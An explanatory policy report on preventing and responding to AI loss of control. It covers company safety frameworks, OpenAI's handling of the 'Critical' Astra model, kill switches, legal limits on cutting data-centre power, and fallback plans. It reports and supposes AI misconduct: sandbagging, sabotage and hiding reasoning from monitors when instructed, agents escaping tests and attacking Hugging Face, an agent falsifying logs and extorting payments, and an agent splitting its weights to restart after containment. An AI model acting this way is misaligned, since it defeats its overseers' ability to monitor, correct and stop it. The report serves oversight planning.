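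Some industries limit estimated risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of records on pumps, valves and power failures. Nobody has such records for losing control of an advanced AI, so any estimate would rest largely on judgement.

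Governments can also ban an activity outright, as a 2026 California proposal to cap recursive self-improvement would do in part. The activity is hard to define because AI already helps write the code for its successors, so a ban would have to specify how much help is too much. A ban would also conflict with company plans. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, describes building an automated AI researcher, while finding ways to keep people involved, as one of the company's main goals.

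### What the companies have written

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm can be instantaneous without being irremediable, so a cyberattack with immediate effects could qualify even if engineers could later repair everything it broke.

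In April 2025 OpenAI applied these conditions and chose three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It thought harm from self-improvement might be impossible to remedy because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track. OpenAI left out the ability to replicate, gather resources and resist shutdown, although this is much closer to what most people mean by losing control. It considered that danger too poorly understood to set a threshold and left it as a subject for research. The slow dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be even harder to include, because no test of a single model could measure it.

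Each area has two levels. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

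Google DeepMind has a threshold aimed more directly at loss of control. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. As a safeguard, DeepMind proposes automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. A second level covers models that might defeat that monitoring, and DeepMind had only a research programme for those.

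Anthropic once made the firmest promise of the three. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. *TIME* reported that the company would now delay only if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

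The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own obligations, which include publishing Risk Reports, with provision for external review. The reports cover dangers such as a trusted model with wide access sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic has therefore moved from fixed capability limits towards case-by-case estimates of risk. This lets the company take good safeguards into account, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict when it would stop.

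### Seoul, California and the call for red lines

Many of these frameworks grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Governments at Seoul also agreed to work on shared thresholds, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none. Lawmakers instead began to require companies to write frameworks and follow them. GovAI counts laws in California and New York and the EU's AI Act among the rules that build on the companies' policies.

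California's governor had also asked for advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes "potentially irreversible harms". They recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents, but they proposed no shutdown rule and named no capability at which development should stop.

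The group discussed thresholds mainly as a way to decide which companies a law should cover, for instance by how much computing power they use in training. A company that exceeds such a threshold has more duties, but it has not broken a rule. The group preferred to gather evidence first, which makes sense if somebody can still act on the evidence when it arrives. That is doubtful when the harm is irreversible, and the report did not settle who would order a stop or when.

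In September 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They left governments to negotiate the specific lines, but the organisers' examples included keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human approval.

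Another example was a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. This comes closest to a rule against irreversible loss of control, but it would need a definition of "immediately". The two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September 2026 would be quick enough for most harms, but far too slow for harm that doubled every ten minutes.

### What happened when a model reached the line

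OpenAI's limit on hacking ability matters for loss of control as well as crime. OpenAI warned in its framework that a model able to get around the company's sandboxes and monitors could leave the company unable to track any other risk. The first real test of the limit came in August 2026, with a model called Astra.

OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical ability, and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests confirmed that Astra had this ability. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a well-protected browser and took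 full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
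| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its own rule. The framework called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI stopped only some work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. That might comply if the new controls counted as safeguards fit for a Critical model, which was for OpenAI to decide. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after the first warning, it still described the update as a future step. No outside body had to approve any of this. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

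The limit did change what OpenAI did, though the pause was partly due to the attack on Hugging Face. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. But Astra crossed the limit anyway, and customers had access to it 27 days after the first warning. The limit worked as a checkpoint, so its value depended on how good the safeguards were.

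One of those safeguards, monitoring a model's written reasoning, was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, which is good evidence about its normal behaviour. Still, DeepMind planned to rely on this monitoring at its first level, and Astra's results suggest that the safeguard may not last.

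### Can a company bind itself?

The main argument for setting a limit early is that people judge danger more honestly when they have no product to launch. OpenAI had spent heavily on Astra by August 2026, but it acted within a day of the warning. A threshold written 16 months earlier made it harder for the company to argue that nothing had changed.

Companies can change the rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. In 2025, OpenAI revised its rules so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a Critical model in those circumstances, although it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. The clause is narrower than this suggests, because OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change,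 avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival, though this last condition is a low standard if the rival is reckless.

Revising a policy doesn't always weaken it. Anthropic published version 3.3 of its policy in May 2026 and version 3.4 six weeks later, as one would expect when the science is moving quickly. OpenAI's changes in August mostly added precautions. The better answer is to make rules slower to weaken than to strengthen. A law could let a company tighten a limit at once but require public notice and outside approval before it loosened one.

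Competition gives governments a further reason to set the same limit for everyone. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all leading companies accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they argued shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

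They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. A lower score means better prediction. This would give companies a common measure, but it would not show what a model can do with tools or whether it obeys instructions. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought OpenAI's proposal amounted to no limits at all. That is too harsh, since a limit that moves can still stop a company today, but this one can't stop anyone until somebody decides where it starts, who checks it and what the penalty is.

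Checking compliance matters most when the rivals are countries. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors, so countries that kept their promise couldn't be sure that others had.

A fixed limit can also prevent risk from rising gradually. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and a company approves each one because the increase is small, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times what it was at the start. OpenAI guards against this in its biological threshold by always comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the opposite effect, because the comparison gets easier to pass as competitors become more dangerous.

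### What if nobody knows where the line should be?

A limit is less useful if it is set in the wrong place. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 essay, makes this criticism of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. A model can reach that level by making AI progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for "several months". If that means seven months, AI would advance by nearly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the rule applied. Anthropic had used a twofold speed-up. OpenAI's rule also applies as soon as a model becomes a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could happen much earlier, but OpenAI does not explain how to tell when a model has become one.

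The essay also objects that outsiders tested GPT-5.5 in the other tracked areas but not for self-improvement. Measurement seems to remain a problem with OpenAI's later models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists tests for the Critical level in its biology and cybersecurity sections, but only for the High level in its self-improvement section. The essay proposes halting development once an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months.

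That follows the usual engineering answer to uncertainty, which is to set the limit well before the feared point. How far before depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, developers test for it every *m* months, and it keeps growing for *r* months after a test reveals a problem. If tests may also understate the ability by a factor of *u*, the limit should be no higher than the feared level divided by

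*u* × 2^((*m* + *r*)/*d*)

With invented values of four months for doubling, two months between tests, six months for the response and a factor of two for error, this comes to 2 × 2² = 8, so the limit should be at most an eighth of the feared level. If development stopped as soon as a test revealed the problem, *r* would be zero and the limit could be about a third of the feared level. The difference is much larger when progress is faster. If the ability doubled every two months, the limit would have to be a thirty-second of the feared level with the six-month response, but a quarter with an immediate stop. A company that intends to keep training while it builds safeguards therefore needs a much lower limit than one that will stop.

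This calculation still needs an estimate of the feared level. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, a limit based on the lowest might forbid models that people already use safely, and one based on the highest might come far too late. Safety margins deal well with slow responses and inaccurate tests, but they can't settle a disagreement about whether the danger exists.

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability by more than any safety margin allows for. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do. Its framework calls for a cautious upper estimate if a model might be underperforming on purpose, but this applies only once someone suspects the model. OpenAI's response to Astra was better, because the company acted when it could not rule out danger. Applying that standard strictly to every danger would stop almost all development, though, since nobody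 can prove that a capable system lacks a hidden ability. The standard is easier to defend for the few abilities that could make recovery impossible.

The July attack is the best evidence that a limit can give a false sense of security. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had only a High rating, so the rule about halting development did not apply to it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left other tests unmonitored. Limits on behaviour can fill this gap because they apply whatever a model's rating. If the monitoring had been turned on and the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August had already been in force, an alarm when an agent first reached the internet on May 26 could have led to a pause that day.

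## What would it take to shut down a system that is out of control?

Pausing the agents that day would have been easy because they were running on OpenAI's own machines. Shutdown gets harder when the machines belong to another company, when nobody knows where they are, or when hospitals and banks also depend on them. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American think tank RAND, says a cutoff switch at a single site is "probably technically trivial" and can be as simple as unplugging a cable. He says doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

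### Where can people intervene?

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how this idea could apply to AI. It describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from the hardware up to the software and communications that let a system act. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out a shutdown, and that owner may not be the company that built the model. A shutdown can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

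The table applies this approach to five points of intervention and adds grid electricity. The times are rough estimates and assume the owner has already agreed to act and has practised doing so.

| Point of intervention | Who can act | Time needed | What else it disrupts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | That customer's other work | The agent has other accounts, or no customer is running it |
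| Model service | Developer or hosting company | Minutes | Every product that relies on the model | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Chip or server | Data centre operator | Minutes | Other jobs on the same machine | The system is also running elsewhere |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every other customer in the building | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
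| Network connections | Internet companies and data centre operators | Minutes for one link, perhaps days for many | Everyone who shares the links | Somebody misses a connection |
| Grid electricity | Utility or grid operator | Minutes physically, much longer legally | The whole building, and possibly the local grid | The site has its own power |

The right response depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an internet address or restricting access to the model could be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require companies that have never worked together to take several broader actions at once.

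A model that runs on many machines cannot be stopped by unplugging one of them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown could save a lot of time, since most of the delay in September came after a person had begun checking the escaped agent.

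Automatic shutdown works best when it is narrow. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000. If each alarm ends only the run that caused it, ten harmless tasks fail each day, which is a nuisance. If each alarm shuts down the whole service, every customer loses it ten times a day, and the company will soon turn the monitor off.

A company may also be reluctant to use a switch that works. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. Companies do sometimes accept large costs, as OpenAI did when it paused training and when it shelved a finished model, but in neither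 case did it switch off a service that customers were already paying for.

A shutdown also becomes more disruptive for everyone else over time. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards are improving. A broad shutdown that would be an inconvenience today could therefore interrupt essential services in a few years, unless those services can run without AI.

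### Hosted, licensed, stolen and open copies

A hosted model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents, so the developer's own controls are enough to stop it, as they were for the agents in the July and September incidents.

If someone steals the weights, none of those controls would affect the stolen copy, even if the developer switched off its entire service. Responders would have to find the machines running the copy and persuade or compel whoever controls them to shut it down. That might be fairly quick if the thief had rented computers from a cooperative cloud company, but close to hopeless if a foreign government had taken the weights for its own use. If an agent had copied itself onto hacked machines, there would be no thief to arrest, but the machines' owners would probably want it removed.

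Open-weight models are even harder to shut down, because most people who have a copy are doing nothing wrong. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and authorities somehow found and deleted 99% of the copies, they would disrupt 99,000 mostly innocent users and still leave 1,000 copies in circulation. A better response is to stop the machines causing harm, ask hosting companies to refuse to host the model, and protect its likely targets.

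Closed weights can also be outside the developer's control. A developer may license a model to another firm, which runs it on its own or rented hardware. The developer knows who has the copy and can sue if the firm breaks the contract, but it may have no technical way to stop the model.

### Why can't US authorities just cut the power?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut a data centre's electricity, even if the American government decided that it had to. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab released the white paper in October.

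Colgan and colleagues make cutting grid power the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most expensive response. First, somebody has to detect the problem. The developer or cloud company can then disconnect the system from the network and cancel its credentials, and the developer can shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut the facility, or authorities can try to force internet companies to disconnect it.

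The earlier steps could fail because the developer can't or won't act, because the system is using the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. A long list of safeguards is therefore less reassuring. Four safeguards that each failed 10% of the time would all fail together in one case out of 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but might do so in as many as one case out of ten if the same deception could defeat them all.

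A power cut would be most useful in what Colgan and colleagues call a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. An agent that could move to new machines faster than people could detect it and order a power cut would probably survive.

Their example is an agent that a mid-sized firm builds for commercial cyber operations, using a closed model under licence. The firm runs it in a colocation centre, a data centre that rents space to many customers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It also extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's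 monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because it controls neither the modified model nor the hardware.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

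Electricity law was written for a different purpose and does not provide for disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, or for software in one building that harms people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

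The federal government has mostly used its emergency powers over electricity to keep power flowing. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department's orders have generally let generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. Fortune (2026) reported that during a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators. Such an instruction reduces demand on the grid but leaves the computers running, so it would not stop a rogue AI.

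Data centres have backup power because a sudden outage can crash their computers. The Rockefeller Institute's *Cloud, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) describes very large batteries that take over during an outage, along with backup generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

The utility may also be unable to tell whether a shutdown has worked. Demand on the grid falls whether a data centre shuts down or switches to its own power, so a fall in demand doesn't prove that any computers are off. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses the loss of more than three gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Losing that much demand at once can also destabilise the grid, because operators have to keep supply and demand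 in balance.

Some data centres don't need the grid at all, so disconnecting them from it might have little effect on the models inside. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on-site generation is becoming a permanent source of power for data centres. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Elon Musk's company xAI built a gas-turbine plant for its Colossus data centre, which at full strength would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes.

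A power cut works only if detecting the agent, deciding to act, obtaining a court order and exhausting the backup supply take less time than the agent needs to establish itself elsewhere. Suppose detection takes one hour, the decision two and the court order 48, and the generators have fuel for another 24. The agent then has 75 hours. A large model that needs scarce hardware might not have moved by then, but a small one could have. Faster detection would save at most one hour, whereas an operator willing to turn off the servers itself would save 72.

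This is why Colgan and colleagues consider grid disconnection a weak backstop. If private firms won't act voluntarily, they think the realistic route is a court order. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Their case is persuasive for the United States, though much of the delay comes from law and planning, which governments can change. Backup power would remain a problem even if courts acted quickly.

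### Could the chips stop themselves?

A shutdown function inside the chip would work however the building was powered. Mark Nitzberg, who runs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could be designed to stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

A command to stop has to reach the chip, but a chip that needs regular permission to run stops even if somebody has cut its connection. This is a big advantage, but it also makes the design fragile. A permission service that worked 99.99% of the time would still be down for about 53 minutes a year, and an outage of just over a minute could stop every chip that depended on it.

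The designers could let chips run for an hour without a message, which would prevent most accidental shutdowns. But a dangerous system could run for up to an hour after the authorities withdrew permission. That delay is tolerable if the system needs days to spread. The hypothetical agent from earlier, which doubled every ten minutes, would grow from one copy to 64 in that hour.

The authorities would also need to know which chips to stop. A chip doesn't identify the model it is running, so somebody has to trace the model to particular machines or cut off many uninvolved users. Shutdown functions in chips could make an order faster to carry out, but the authorities would still have to find the agent and decide to act.

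Chips already in use would lack the function. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and every new one had the function, a quarter of all chips would still lack it after two years. In practice the share would probably be larger, because manufacturers in some countries might not cooperate and foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid hardware that another government could turn off. If only data-centre chips had the function, it would also not stop small models from running on home computers.

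The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that mandatory kill switches would cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. That is hard to believe of a switch that affects one company's servers. But a single signal controlling most of the world's AI chips would be dangerous, because one fault or one hacker could stop them all. Giving each large data centre a separate signal would limit the damage. This seems worth developing for new sites, but nobody should rely on it in an emergency any time soon.

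### What if the system has spread around the world?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an extreme case, in which an AI system has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. Each response could have global reach, and the United States might be able to carry it out alone at short notice.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that sends damaging surges through electronics below. A single American test explosion over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, more than 1,000 miles away, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. But each explosion produces a very strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous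 United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. They would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

Even then, the target might survive. At full strength the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The attack could therefore wreck power grids that people need while leaving the rogue system's computers intact. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer doubts that the option would be viable.

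The second response is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Stopping the routing of traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier, because only 12 organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have American headquarters. But many other computers keep copies of the directory's records, so most lookups might continue for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory.

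Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and certain groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. The shutdown would also interrupt financial systems, public safety and the controls of critical infrastructure. At best, it would stop the AI from spreading, but existing copies would remain and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

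The third response is to release software against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This would do less direct damage to infrastructure. The hunter could also have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue system had to use whatever computers it could find. But the hunter would need strong hacking skills and perhaps as much independence as its target, which might make it impossible to control.

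Vermeer considers such software more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. According to Vox, Soares was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and put great weight on prevention.

Vermeer's results depend partly on his decision to leave out local measures, including cutting power to data centres, and on his assumption that there would be no time to start negotiating with other countries. The study is good evidence that the United States shouldn't expect to improvise a global shutdown. It is much weaker evidence of what several countries could do with prepared teams and an agreed plan. Vermeer thinks such preparation could allow faster and less destructive responses.

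### From alarm to confirmed stop

Most shutdowns would be smaller than this. One example would be shutting down the agent in the colocation centre that Colgan and colleagues describe. The events and times from the first alarm onwards are invented.

A hospital might find an account that none of its staff created, and within hours two other organisations might find similar accounts, along with invoices for consulting work they never ordered. Investigators would need to know where the attack was coming from and whether a person was directing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) identified this kind of attribution as a key need, based on four RAND simulations in which American national security leaders responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

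By 3pm investigators have traced the payments and network traffic to the firm. The firm checks its logs and reports that its agent is behaving normally, so the investigators ask the data centre for its own traffic records, which the agent can't edit. At 5pm those records show connections from the firm's servers to all three victims.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. The best choice is to disconnect the firm's servers from the network and then switch them off individually, which works whether the building is using grid power or generators. Closing the accounts the firm knows about would miss those the agent created, and shutting down the whole building would cut off its other tenants.

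Only the data centre's operator can do this. It needs an emergency contact who answers the phone and a contract that lets it suspend a customer without notice. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. If the operator refuses, the investigators have to go to court, which delays the remaining steps in this timeline by days.

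The operator agrees at 6pm, but the agent may also have rented machines elsewhere. Cloud companies search for servers paid for through the firm's billing account and find 12 at two other sites. At 8pm all three operators disconnect their machines together, so that no known copy has time to react to the loss of the others. The two-hour wait gives the agent more time to do harm, so if it were interfering with patients' treatment, the investigators should disconnect the first site at once and accept the risk that other copies react.

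Eleven hours have passed since the hospital's report, and switching off the machines took only a few minutes of that. The investigators preserve the disks, which may show where else the agent went, and the victims replace their passwords and remove the accounts it created.

When the disconnected servers go silent, the victims know only that those servers have stopped. They keep watching for the agent's accounts and methods in case copies are running elsewhere. If they had a 20% chance each day of noticing an active copy, the chance of missing it for *n* days would be 0.8^*n*, which falls below 5% after 14 days. Investigators could therefore be fairly confident within two weeks that the attack had ended, but not that every copy was gone, because this monitoring would miss an inactive copy.

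## What should a fallback plan contain besides a shutdown?

If the hospital harmed by the agent in that example had also relied on the same model to read scans and check prescriptions, switching the model off would have caused a second emergency on its wards. A fallback plan is a set of steps, prepared in advance, for when normal safeguards fail. Besides the shutdown, it has to cover how people notice trouble, keep essential work going while a system is off, and decide when it is safe to turn it back on.

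### Noticing trouble and deciding that it is real

Intelligence agencies try to foresee attacks by listing likely early signs, such as troops moving towards a border, and watching for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method, called indications and warning, to AI. Its seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. The institute calls a sign an indicator while it is only theoretical, and an indication once somebody has documented it. It found documented cases of all seven, so the important questions now are where and how often they occur.

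The institute's scale runs from level 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs, to level 5, where corrections no longer work. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. It reached a real company but was an isolated incident, which suggests level 2. It also did measurable harm, one of the criteria for level 4. Anyone who ties emergency actions to these levels should decide beforehand how to classify such cases, or responders could spend the first hours arguing about which level applies.

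Next, somebody has to check whether the warning is real. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and investigators have a check that confirms 95% of real alarms but also wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. An alarm that passes the check has only about a 4.5% chance of being real, because false alarms are far more common. If it passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the chance rises to about 69%. It therefore makes sense to take minor, reversible steps after the first check, such as isolating one machine, and to save more disruptive ones for after the second. But the second check adds nothing if it relies on the same evidence as the first, such as logs that the agent can falsify.

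The warning then has to reach someone with the authority to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now provides one for its own work, but it doesn't cover when a company should call the government or when a customer should stop using a model. The report recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protected channels for employees who raise concerns. Rehearsals might expose communication failures like OpenAI's in May.

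### Containing a system and restarting it

How to contain a system depends partly on whether it is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial if an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental if it results from systems interacting too fast or people relying on them too much. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that people can quickly reset, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial cases, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each approved at a higher level than the last and kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

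Responders may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. Even the July agents, which were only trying to get test answers, got back online after the first clean-up. It seems safer to assume an adversary at first, because responders who mistake one for an accident will reset the circuit breaker and let it back in.

Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt one data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict computing or networks more widely. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could endanger billions of people. He suggests moving to a higher class once the incident has done roughly as much damage as a measure in that class would do.

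Suppose a network shutdown would cost $64 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage, a total that doubles every day. Officials who wait until the damage equals the cost of the shutdown will act after six days and lose $128 billion in total, whereas acting at once would have cost $65 billion. But if the damage had stopped by itself at $10 billion, waiting would have avoided an unnecessary shutdown. As long as damage grows without sudden jumps, this rule never costs more than about twice what someone with perfect foresight would have lost. That is a good guarantee for a recoverable incident. It fails if the AI system could disable the shutdown during the six days, so officials facing that danger have to act on the damage they expect instead of waiting for it to reach the cost of the shutdown.

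Containment stops a system from doing more harm but may not remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions while the system still exists would bring back the original threat. He imagines an agent that has split its weights among many people's devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the restrictions are easing, it restarts the agent. This scenario is speculative, and he accepts that such an agent might run very slowly. Still, the only nearly certain remedies he identifies are keeping the restrictions indefinitely or replacing the affected hardware, and few governments would choose either.

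Meanwhile, the system's work has to continue. One way to do this is rollback, which means replacing the system with an earlier version or a backup. A developer could redirect its customers' requests to an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust, perhaps only for the riskiest uses. But the older model may share the fault. For example, falling back on GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have achieved little because it also took part in the attack.

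Recovery also means repairing what the system changed. If it has been altering records for three weeks, last night's backup contains the alterations. Staff need a backup from before the alterations began and a way to re-enter the genuine work done since. Gruetzemacher would consider even a fast recovery inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power or left people unable to change course later.

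Before a full restart, reviewers should know what caused the failure and have evidence that the repair addresses it. OpenAI had not found the cause when it resumed its tests in July. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnostics. An organisation could then let the system give advice while staff make the decisions, and compare its advice with their decisions for a while before letting it act.

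### When no response would work

These steps are for cases where regaining control would be, in Gruetzemacher's terms, "extremely costly" but not "impossible". Because no recovery plan can work in the impossible cases, he wants governments to identify them in advance and change the conditions so that regaining control would be "extremely costly" instead.

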